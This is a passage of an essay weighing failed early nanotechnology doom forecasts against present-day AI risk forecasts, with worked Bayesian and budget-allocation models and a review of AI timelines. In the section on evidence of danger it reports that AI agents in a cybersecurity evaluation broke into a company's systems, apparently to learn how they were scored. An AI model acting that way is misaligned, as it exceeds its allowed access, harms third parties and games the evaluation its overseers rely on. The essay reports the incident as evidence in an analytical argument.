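Garfinkel had anticipated the point about age, and replied that twenty is not all that young and that Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject and was already deeply involved with the people who discussed it. Yudkowsky also started an institute partly because of the belief, which makes it more serious than a school essay. The old belief closely resembled the new one, in that both were unusually confident predictions of doom from an emerging technology.

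A disavowed forecast stays on the record, but the record can become a less useful guide to the future if the forecaster has understood what went wrong. The evidence that Yudkowsky has understood his error is mixed. In a later dialogue, he quoted the dates he had given in a 1999 message and accepted that readers might find them relevant. He excused his younger self for giving no probability distribution, saying that hardly anybody gave one in 1999. Yet less than a year after that message, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, so the lack of a distribution was not the problem.

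Garfinkel looked for a passage in which Yudkowsky applied lessons from the failed forecast to his forecasts about AI, and did not find one. In accounts of his early mistakes, Yudkowsky mostly explains why he was slow to see that a superintelligence might be hostile. He has since said that he avoids predicting particular years for AI. He may have learned this from the failure, though it also makes his forecasts harder to score.

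The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but objected to how Garfinkel used the record. He argued that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many people have no embarrassing forecasts because they have never made a bold one. Ngo thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give a lot of weight to the general direction of his views, because people rarely identify an important problem early.

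Garfinkel answered that being unusually innovative doesn't in itself mean someone's probabilities deserve unusual weight. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, added that the exact probabilities matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to fund. Work to prevent extinction from a pandemic can make a difference in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in half of futures if the figure is 50%. Ngo replied that funders should treat Yudkowsky's view of the world as one of several and let each guide a share of their decisions, rather than adopt his numbers.

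Ngo is persuasive about where to look for ideas, but his argument gives much less support to anyone's predicted dates. Drexler was a pioneer too, and taking him seriously early did not make people any better at guessing when a nanofactory would appear.

### How much one failure should count

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can combine a failed forecast with other information. The figures in this example are illustrative.

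Suppose a group is either reliable, in which case 90% of its confident forecasts come true, or unreliable, in which case 30% do. Before seeing any results, an observer thinks the two are equally likely. The chance that the group's next forecast is right is therefore:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%

Then a forecast fails. This happens 10% of the time with a reliable group and 70% of the time with an unreliable one, so the chance that the group is reliable falls to:

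(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%

After one failure, the chance that its next forecast is right has fallen a lot, to 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3, or about 38%.

Now suppose the observer finds direct evidence about the next forecast that is ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The odds before this evidence are 0.375 to 0.625, or 0.6 to 1. Multiplying by ten gives 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

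| Direct evidence, compared with what a false forecast would lead one to expect | No failure | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as likely | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| Equally likely, so no help | 60% | 38% | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 75% | 55% | 48% |
| Ten times as likely | 94% | 86% | 82% |

The first failure lowers the probability by 22 percentage points when there is no useful direct evidence, and by about 8 when the direct evidence is strong. The second failure matters less, because the observer already thinks the group is probably unreliable and even an unreliable group is right 30% of the time.

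A cherry-picked failure is weaker evidence that a group is unreliable. If a critic searches ten of the group's forecasts for a failure to publish, a reliable group that is right 90% of the time would still have at least one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65), and an unreliable group would almost always have one. Learning only that the critic found a failure lowers the chance that the next forecast is right from 60% to about 54%, whereas a failure in a forecast chosen at random would lower it to 38%. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast deserves more weight than a cherry-picked failure because it helped to decide what he did with his life, and nobody had to search through minor remarks to find it.

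The example is too simple in at least two ways. It treats all confident forecasts as equally hard to get right, but a forecast that AI will kill everyone is correct only if AI arrives and several other things go wrong. It also assumes the direct evidence comes from outside the group. Someone who trusts Yudkowsky's arguments because they trust Yudkowsky would be counting the same evidence twice.

### How much evidence a warning needs

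Philosophers had a similar argument about nanotechnology before it was clear whether the early forecasts would come true. The boom in nanotechnology funding had created a demand for people to study its ethics, and *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis described attempts to build a new academic field partly modelled on bioethics.

In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) accused many of the participants of a sleight of hand. He said they began with a possibility, such as molecular manufacturing within twenty to fifty years, then dropped the "if" and insisted that society prepare now for an age of abundance. Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wrote mainly about proposals to enhance human bodies and minds, but he named the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology as a source of the argument about abundance.

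He objected partly because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". Discussing immortality and thought-controlled machines left ethicists less time for technologies that already existed. One of his examples was deep-brain stimulation, which treats tremors and severe depression through implanted electrodes and can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He also thought that talk of molecular manufacturing distracted people from the new materials that nanotechnologists were actually making.

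Nordmann did not oppose all thought about the future. He contrasted these debates with the response to global warming, where people first made sure that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. He was also happy for philosophers to use far-fetched technologies as thought experiments, as long as nobody mistook them for predictions. *Against nanoethics*, an article on Richard Jones's website Soft Machines, applied his argument to molecular nanotechnology.

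In *Time and Nanotech*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist*, Phoenix accepted part of this position. He agreed that ordinary ethical tools were good enough for near-term nanotechnology and that people should not confuse it with molecular manufacturing, but he did not think they should ignore molecular manufacturing. Many scientists were unsure whether it would work, which he called "an appropriate scientific position". Since nobody could rule out a system that made large products or even copies of itself, he wanted planning to begin well in advance. This argument is more modest than his 2003 claim to have very little doubt. Nordmann disliked this kind of argument because a great many things are impossible to rule out.

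In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that speculation was not the real issue. If ethicists avoided it, scientists would have no guidance until a technology was in use, and some of the most important ethical work would never get done. She thought people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, whether or not the problem was current or likely. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for an improbable harm if the harm is bad enough.

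Grunwald, who has studied how people assess future technologies, took a position between them. He accepted speculation only if writers made clear what kind of knowledge they were claiming, and he did not think it should count as applied ethics.

Nordmann was right about the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's dates. Nanofactories had not arrived by 2020, so preparing for them by then would have been wasted effort. The waste was small because so few people worked on the subject. In the same paper, he also criticised Bostrom for saying that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could exclude it. Anyone who followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have saved some effort on nanofactories but also put off thinking about AI. Roache's approach would have avoided that mistake, but it needs a limit on how improbable a danger can be and still be worth preparing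 for.

#### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A satirical post on the EA Forum in 2025 took the arithmetic to its extreme. The author, in character, revived the old plan to build friendly AI before nanobots could destroy the world. If humanity's future might contain 10^52 lives, a figure taken from Bostrom, then a project with a 10^-40 chance of saving it is worth:

10^52 × 10^-40 = 10^12 lives

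The author, who offered to do the job for $1 million a year, used GiveWell's figure of $3,000 as the cost of saving a life. At that cost, donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion, and since there is some chance that the number of future lives is infinite, they should spend an infinite amount.

The joke works because nobody can distinguish a probability of 10^-40 from zero, or rule out that the project is equally likely to cause the disaster. The same calculation would justify almost anything. The joke is a good objection to defending work on a danger solely by the size of the stakes.

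Most people who warn about AI do not argue from tiny probabilities. Garfinkel criticised Yudkowsky as too pessimistic, but he still put the chance of disaster at a few per cent, and people take precautions against far smaller losses at those odds. Yudkowsky thought disaster was likelier than not when he first made his case.

### AI in 2026 and nanotechnology in 2000

The direct evidence for AI in 2026 is much stronger than the evidence for nanotechnology was in 2000. Researchers then could push single atoms around a cold surface, but nobody had even a crude assembler. AI systems already do valuable work, and outsiders can test them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had risen from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%. The two scores are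 not strictly comparable because the research group Epoch AI corrected the test in between, but a correction would not account for most of a rise that large.

Test scores also depend on how people run the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that had features designed by OpenAI.

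Forecasters of nanotechnology in 2000 also had a trend, but it tracked the size of components that manufacturers made by an unrelated process. For AI, researchers can measure the systems themselves. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, and found that it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The trend therefore lacks reliable measurements in the range where forecasters most want to extend it.

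Success on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to harder work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The difference in money is even larger. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists the four companies' planned capital investment for the year. The total is about a thousand times what President Bush requested for the whole National Nanotechnology Initiative for 2003. Not all of that is for AI, and investors can be wrong. But many nanotechnology forecasts depended on a large research programme that never began, whereas the AI programme is already under way.

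Few specialists in 2000 thought molecular manufacturing was worth putting a date on. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely most of them were to agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. Their median answer was 80%, though their dates were decades apart. By the institute's demanding standard, AI would have to outperform the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is far broader support than Drexler's circle ever had, although a panel of experts can share a mistake.

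#### Evidence that AI will be powerful and evidence that it will kill everyone

All of this bears mainly on whether very capable AI will arrive. It says less about what such an AI would do.

There is also some direct evidence of danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. People who worried about replicators in 2000 could not point to anything similar. The incident makes it more believable that developers will struggle to control more capable systems, but it is far from being evidence that those systems will exterminate humanity.

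In the illustrative table, a forecast that AI will soon do much more of people's work might belong in the bottom row, where the nanotechnology failure hardly matters. A forecast that AI is almost certain to kill everyone belongs higher up, because it depends much more on argument and on the judgement of the people making it, so their past overconfidence is more relevant. A reader could reasonably give Yudkowsky's near-certainty much less weight and still think the danger serious.

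### Choosing this episode for the comparison

People compare AI with nanotechnology partly because nanotechnology failed to arrive. Someone defending AI forecasts could instead cite the physicists who warned in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, six years before the first one exploded. Both cases involve a small group, an unfamiliar technology and a frightening conclusion, so a warning about AI can look foolish or wise depending on which case it is compared with.

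Failed forecasts of AI itself may be a closer comparison than nanotechnology. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to equal people within a few decades. They were wrong about the dates, and some were wrong about the method. The field still produced powerful systems later, so repeated missed dates are poor evidence that a technology will never arrive.

Any past prediction that humanity would be extinct by now must have failed if people are alive to examine it, however great the danger was. A long list of failed doomsday predictions is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Forecasts of when a technology will arrive do not have this problem, provided that people survive its arrival. The nanotechnology dates failed because nobody built the machines.

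A fairer comparison would start with a reference class chosen without looking at the outcomes, such as every technology that a group of technically informed people expected within twenty years and considered a threat to civilisation. Someone could then count how many arrived on time, how many arrived late and how many proved as dangerous as the group had feared. The list would include both nanotechnology and the atomic bomb.

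## How to divide effort when one technology's date is uncertain

Anyone who took nanofactories seriously in 2003 had to decide how much time and money to spend on them rather than on pandemics, nuclear war or AI. We can now estimate roughly how much time and money the circle's work took and see which parts lasted.

### What the early bet cost

The bet cost little money. According to tax filings that Open Philanthropy collected, the Foresight Institute took in $814,135 in 2013, and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, took in $2,194. At that rate, the two would have received about $23 million from 1986 to 2013. They probably spent less than that on risk, since Foresight also used its money to promote the technology. The estimate also leaves out unpaid work and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Treder and Phoenix ran on an unknown budget.

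AI risk now attracts far more money. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy alone planned to give about $40 million to technical AI safety research over five months, nearly fifty times Foresight's income for all of 2013. Foundations gave roughly $30 million to $50 million a year to nuclear security in the early 2020s. Governments spend much more on nuclear security and pandemics, but mostly for reasons other than preventing extinction, so it is hard to give a fair total for those risks. The nanotechnology circle's money would have made little difference to either cause.

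Small sums can matter a great deal if the expected events happen. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes bioethics as the closest thing to a success on this scale. Philanthropists and other early funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Heart transplants and research scandals had already raised questions that doctors did not want to spend time on. When American courts and government commissions took up those questions, the bioethicists had done enough work to pass as the experts. Nanotechnology's advocates prepared for a similar moment that never came.

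The bet's greater harm may have been to reputation. Muehlhauser thought the advocates had sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and had spoken dismissively of mainstream chemistry. Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. He called these rough impressions and allowed that doubts about feasibility might fully explain the field's slow growth. Marblestone gave Open Philanthropy a similar account in 2014, saying that many scientists had shunned the field because association with "speculation, dogmatism and alarm" could have damaged their careers. If so, the warnings helped drive away the scientists best able to assess them.

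### What kept its value

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people are nearsighted about time. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. Someone who works directly on a threat decades ahead may choose the wrong risk or the wrong part of the right one, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Money, political influence and committed people hold their value better because they can be useful whichever danger turns out to matter.

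The nanotechnology work divides similarly. The Foresight Institute's scorecards, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's plan for an international authority and Freitas's dust-catching nets were all meant for machines that nobody has built, and nobody has yet had a use for any of the three. Freitas's heat calculation still holds, but it will matter only if somebody comes close to building a replicator.

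The general ideas lasted, and people still use "existential risk" and "differential technological development" when they argue about AI and biology. The Singularity Institute continues as MIRI, the Foresight Institute now supports work on AI, and Bostrom and Drexler both took up AI at Oxford.

Nanotechnology was only partly responsible for this. Bostrom's 2002 paper covered many other dangers, and he could have defined existential risk without Drexler's work. Yudkowsky wanted to build AI before he worried about assemblers. But nanotechnology gave a small group a subject to argue about and a concrete reason to think about extinction years before most academics did.

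### Being right for the wrong reason

The decision to prioritize AI looks better today than the forecast behind it. Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, by about 2010, but the race he expected never happened. Still, his institute was studying how to control a superintelligence years before most AI researchers took the question seriously. When deep learning made the question pressing, a small literature on it already existed.

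It is harder to say whether the outcome was good, because nobody can yet measure whether the early work made AI safer, and the same work may have brought AI closer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Even a clearly good outcome would not show that Yudkowsky's decision was good, because the quality of the decision depends on what he could have known at the time. He knew of a trend that pointed to about 2035 but set it aside, and he gave nanotechnology only a few per cent chance of arriving after 2020. If he had managed to rush a seed AI to completion, he would have accepted extra danger to beat a technology that was not about to arrive, and in that situation haste lowers the chance of survival. He was also lucky to choose AI.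 Someone who picked at random from the three dangerous fields named in Joy's 2000 essay would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing the one that included it.

A funder who copied this decision because it turned out well would be copying its weakest part, the confident date. Yudkowsky set a better example later, when he found a mistake in his argument about benevolent superintelligence and changed the institute's goal.

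### A model for splitting a budget

Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide between risk A, which matters only if a certain technology arrives in time, and a group of other risks that matter in any case. Let *p* be the probability that the technology arrives in time, and *x* the amount that the funder spends on risk A. Assume that the value of the work is:

Value = 3*p*√*x* + √(100 − *x*)

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first 25 units spent on a risk achieve as much as the next 75, because people do the most useful things first. The 3 means that if the technology were certain to arrive, a given amount spent on risk A would do three times as much good as the same amount spent on the others.

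At the best split, moving a little money in either direction gains nothing. That happens when:

*x* = 900*p*² / (1 + 9*p*²)

If *p* is 0.9, the funder should spend about 88 units on risk A, and if *p* is 0.1, about 8. The table shows how much the funder loses by getting *p* wrong, as a share of the most it could have achieved.

| Units spent on risk A | Loss if *p* is really 0.9 | Loss if *p* is really 0.1 |
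|---|---|---|
| 88 | None | 40% |
| 69 | 3% | 23% |
| 50 | 9% | 12% |
| 8 | 40% | None |

An even split is never far wrong, but it is seldom the best plan. Someone who thinks that 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely to be the right figure for *p* should average them and plan for 0.5, because value rises in proportion to *p*. The best amount is then 69 units. The introduction to a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes. In this example, making that mistake by splitting evenly loses only about 2% of the value when *p* is 0.5.

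The case for spreading the money comes entirely from diminishing returns, as the model does not assume that the funder dislikes taking risks. If every unit did as much good as the one before, the value would be 3*px* + (100 − *x*), and the funder should spend everything on risk A if *p* is above one third and nothing on it if *p* is below.

The model's recommendation is only as reliable as the probability put into it, and the formula provides no check on whether that probability is right. A funder who took the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's "almost certainly" by 2020 at face value would have set *p* at 0.9 or higher and concluded that concentrating on nanofactories was the right choice.

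#### When concentration still wins

A funder with good evidence that *p* is 0.9 should put most of the money into one risk. Concentrating money can also make sense when small amounts achieve nothing. The Ottawa team had to invent its own microscope before it could place an atom, and ten teams with a tenth of the budget each might never have got that far.

Individuals can also specialise while the community as a whole works on several fields. Expertise takes years to build, and one researcher's time is such a small part of the total that returns hardly diminish over a single career. If a field has too few people, the next person can reasonably work only on that field, as long as somebody is paying attention to the overall balance.

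The strongest defence of the early nanotechnology groups is that the risk they worked on was neglected. The model assumes that nobody else is spending money on risk A or the other risks. If other funders have already put 1,000 units into the other risks, the best amount for risk A rises from 8 units to about 91, even with *p* at 0.1, because an extra unit achieves so little elsewhere. A few people working full time on nanofactories in 2003 may therefore have been a sensible use of the world's resources, even if the technology was unlikely to arrive soon.

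That defence also depends on the money being able to buy something useful. Phoenix's proposed studies of feasibility and cost would probably have been useful, but detailed rules for replicators would not have been, no matter how few people were writing them.

### Preparing for early or late arrival

In 2014 Ord thought that people should do more general work early and more specific work later. He gave four reasons for doing some kinds of work sooner:

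- A change of direction helps more the earlier it happens.
- Training or a better-run organisation pays off for longer.
- Recruitment and fundraising can multiply, so that an hour spent early might produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Some research has to happen in stages, and adding more people at the end cannot replace lost time.

His advice also depended on how soon AI might arrive. He cited a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and a group of leading researchers gave 2050. That left 25 to 35 years to prepare, which seemed like plenty of time to recruit people first. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, attract academics or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

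Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to lean the other way. If a danger arrives late, many people will have had time to work on it. If it arrives early, only those already working can help, so each of them matters more. He compared extra work on AI arriving within twenty years (*S*, for "soon") with extra work on AI arriving in the fifty years after that (*L*, for "later"):

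Value of *S* / value of *L* = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* measures how well people today can judge what work will be useful, and *r* is the total work that each problem will receive before somebody needs the solution. The last ratio is inverted because work has diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort, so the value of the next unit of work is proportional to 1/*r*.

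He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. He then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work in future and keeps growing. In that case the result depends on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has already received. The medians gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which made work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

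Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and weakly favoured doing more to prepare for early AI. The estimates varied too much to support a stronger conclusion. In the first version, the lowest answers to each question give a ratio of 0.12, and the highest give 153.

His argument would have supported some work on early nanotechnology in 2003 for the same reason. Few people were doing it, and if nanofactories had arrived in 2010, it would have been too late to prepare. But his argument would not have supported the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's confidence. In his formula, even a low probability can justify work on an early danger, so nobody needs to exaggerate the probability to make the case.

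He also thought that if work on early AI grew large enough to suggest that people were sure AI was coming soon, they might "look silly when the threat doesn't materialise on schedule", which could make it harder to get attention for AI that came later.

### Planning on short AI timelines

By 2026 forecasters disagreed by decades about when very capable AI would arrive, but almost all of them expected it sooner than they once had. Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* cites Helen Toner's observation that "short timelines" once meant ten to twenty years and "long timelines" more than thirty. Now people with short timelines expect very capable AI within about five years, and many of those with long timelines expect it in ten or twenty.

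Ord's examples include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. They forecast different things, so their dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026–2027 | "Almost certainly" by 2030 |
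| Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% between 2027 and some time after 2050 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | Broad |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% between 3 and 100 years away |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Broad |

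In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus, in its list of questions on AGI, showed October 2032 for the first general AI system.

The ranges for AI are much wider than those for nanotechnology. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology originally put only ten years between the date when nanotechnology "might" arrive and the date by which it "almost certainly" would, and Yudkowsky put 95% of his probability within an eighteen-year span. Kokotajlo, whom people often cite for his early dates, still gives a one-in-ten chance that AI will take more than about 25 years.

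Ord argues that a planner should plan for the whole range of possible dates. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

#### The case for concentrating on the next few years

A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Broad Timelines* agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on the possibility of AI arriving early. The commenter put the chance of AI fully automating AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

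The commenter also had reasons other than probability for focusing on early AI. Few people were working on the problem yet, so each could do more, and it was easier to design useful measures for a world much like the present one. An early arrival would probably also be more dangerous, so there was more risk to remove. The commenter expected work aimed at early AI to remain fairly useful if AI came late, but thought that work aimed at late AI tended to be less useful if AI came early.

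Another commenter disputed Ord's impression that people working on AI risk were already hedging strongly against AI arriving early. The commenter argued that many of them were researching problems other than how to align AI, such as AI's effects on society, without asking how anybody would solve those problems in only a few years. The commenter wanted more effort to delay AI.

#### The case for keeping slower projects

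Ord accepts that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early AI. But he worries that the specialists may have gone beyond hedging against early AI and begun to bet on it. He admits he cannot be sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

The longer AI takes, the less the world will resemble today's. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be in the lead, the technology may have changed, and governments may consider laws that are unthinkable now. Ord therefore gives less weight to plans that depend on present leaders or methods. He also wants people to keep founding research fields, training students and writing books, although these take years to produce results.

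Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. The book is then a better choice than the best quick project if, without any deadline, it would be worth more than 1.25 times as much (1/0.8). If the chance were 50%, it would have to be worth more than twice as much. Ord also thinks that direct work on AI may be worth more now, while few people do it, which would raise both thresholds. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

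The disagreement about dates therefore matters most to people choosing between options of similar value. A researcher whose slow project is five times as good as any quick one should continue it under either forecast, unless working now has a very large advantage.

In the same 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord agreed that work aimed at early AI is more concrete and more neglected, but he still recommended a balanced portfolio.

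The rules written for nanofactories have gone unused, which gives some reason to doubt that work aimed at an early date transfers well to a later one. AI researchers have an advantage because they can test their methods on working systems and learn which ones fail. But those methods may not work on much more capable systems, so it would be risky to assume that work for the next three years will also be enough for the next thirty.

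### Practices that would have helped

The episode suggests four habits for people who work on a danger with an uncertain date. Each has a serious drawback.

#### State the conditions

A forecast should include its conditions and an estimate of how likely they are to be met. Drexler's fifteen-year answer to the Senate depended on generous funding, but he didn't say how likely that funding was, so nobody could work out from his answer how soon to worry.

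The drawback is that audiences drop the conditions. *AI 2027* describes one plausible course of events, but many news outlets reported it as a prediction for that year. One of its co-authors explained in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He moved to 2028 when the draft was nearly finished, and rewriting it would have taken a lot of work. A critic replied that if 2027 passes uneventfully, many people will dismiss the authors and miss the point. Another commenter defended early dates, arguing that it can be right to warn people about something less than 50% likely.

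Ord suggests saying in ordinary conversation that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is accurate and short, though a headline writer could still shorten it to "2030".

#### Set dated checkpoints

Before starting, a group can write down what it expects to see by certain dates and what it will do if it doesn't see them. This works better than waiting for the final date, because people can stay confident in a narrow forecast for a long time while it is turning out to be wrong.

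Suppose somebody in 2003 had translated the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's "might", "likely" and "almost certainly" into a 20% chance of nanofactories by 2010, 60% by 2015 and 95% by 2020. At the end of 2015, the "likely" date, there are none. Of the remaining 40 percentage points, 35 fall in the next five years, so the forecaster's chance of nanofactories by 2020 is now 35/40, or about 88%, down only slightly from 95%.

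Now suppose the forecaster had begun with only an even chance that the schedule was sound, and assumed that otherwise nothing would arrive by 2020. A sound schedule leaves the world without nanofactories at the end of 2015 in 40% of cases, and an unsound one always does. The chance that the schedule is sound falls to:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

For a forecaster with some doubt about the schedule, the chance of nanofactories by 2020 falls from about 48% in 2003 to 25% at the end of 2015. In the budget model, this forecaster would cut spending on risk A from 67 units to 36, while a forecaster who never doubted the schedule would cut it from 89 to 87.

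Checkpoints can also make people give up too early. A donor who abandoned AI when Yudkowsky's date of 2010 passed would have done so two years before deep learning's first famous success. A missed date is a reason to reduce spending and ask what caused the delay, but rarely a reason to stop.

People whose jobs depend on a danger are also badly placed to judge their own checkpoints. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology reviewed its dates in 2008 and pushed them back by about five years. In Muehlhauser's account, conservative legal funders in the United States handled a similar problem better. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one of them, the Scaife Foundation, arguing that the law firms they supported were too close to local businesses and that the movement should compete over ideas in universities. Many foundations read it, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to groups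 that followed his advice.

#### Keep a cheap watch

When a danger looks distant, a few people can follow the field and raise the alarm if it speeds up. Marblestone suggested to Open Philanthropy that somebody should periodically reassess the science and the risks of atomically precise manufacturing. This would be fairly easy for nanofactories, because an observer could track how many operations in a row a laboratory completes, how often they fail, and whether any machine has made a part for another machine.

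But a warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on. If building a research field takes ten years and the signs appear five years ahead, the field will not be ready in time. Ord thinks AI is poorly suited to this approach, because uncertainty about its timing will probably last until the events begin. By then, governments would have only blunt and hurried measures left. Observers could also miss a secret project, which is a bigger problem for a technology that one government might develop alone.

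#### Build skills and defences that transfer

People who learn to judge technical evidence, run an organisation or negotiate rules can use those skills on another danger if the one they prepared for does not appear. Snodin, for example, moved from nanotechnology strategy to testing AI systems.

Some defences also work against more than one kind of disaster. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes between preventing a disaster from starting, responding to stop it from spreading worldwide, and building resilience so that it does not reach everyone. Prevention usually requires knowledge of the technology behind a particular disaster. Emergency food supplies or isolated refuges, however, could help after a war, a pandemic or something nobody predicted, so their value does not depend on one technology's date. They would help much less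 against replicators that consumed the biosphere or a hostile superintelligence that hunted down survivors.

General preparation can also become an excuse for avoiding the hard problem. Ord warned that some research needs a long series of steps, and that money or influence can't replace missing steps at the last minute. Transferable skills make it easy for people to leave, as Snodin did, so a funder who wants to keep watching an unlikely danger may have to pay somebody to stay.
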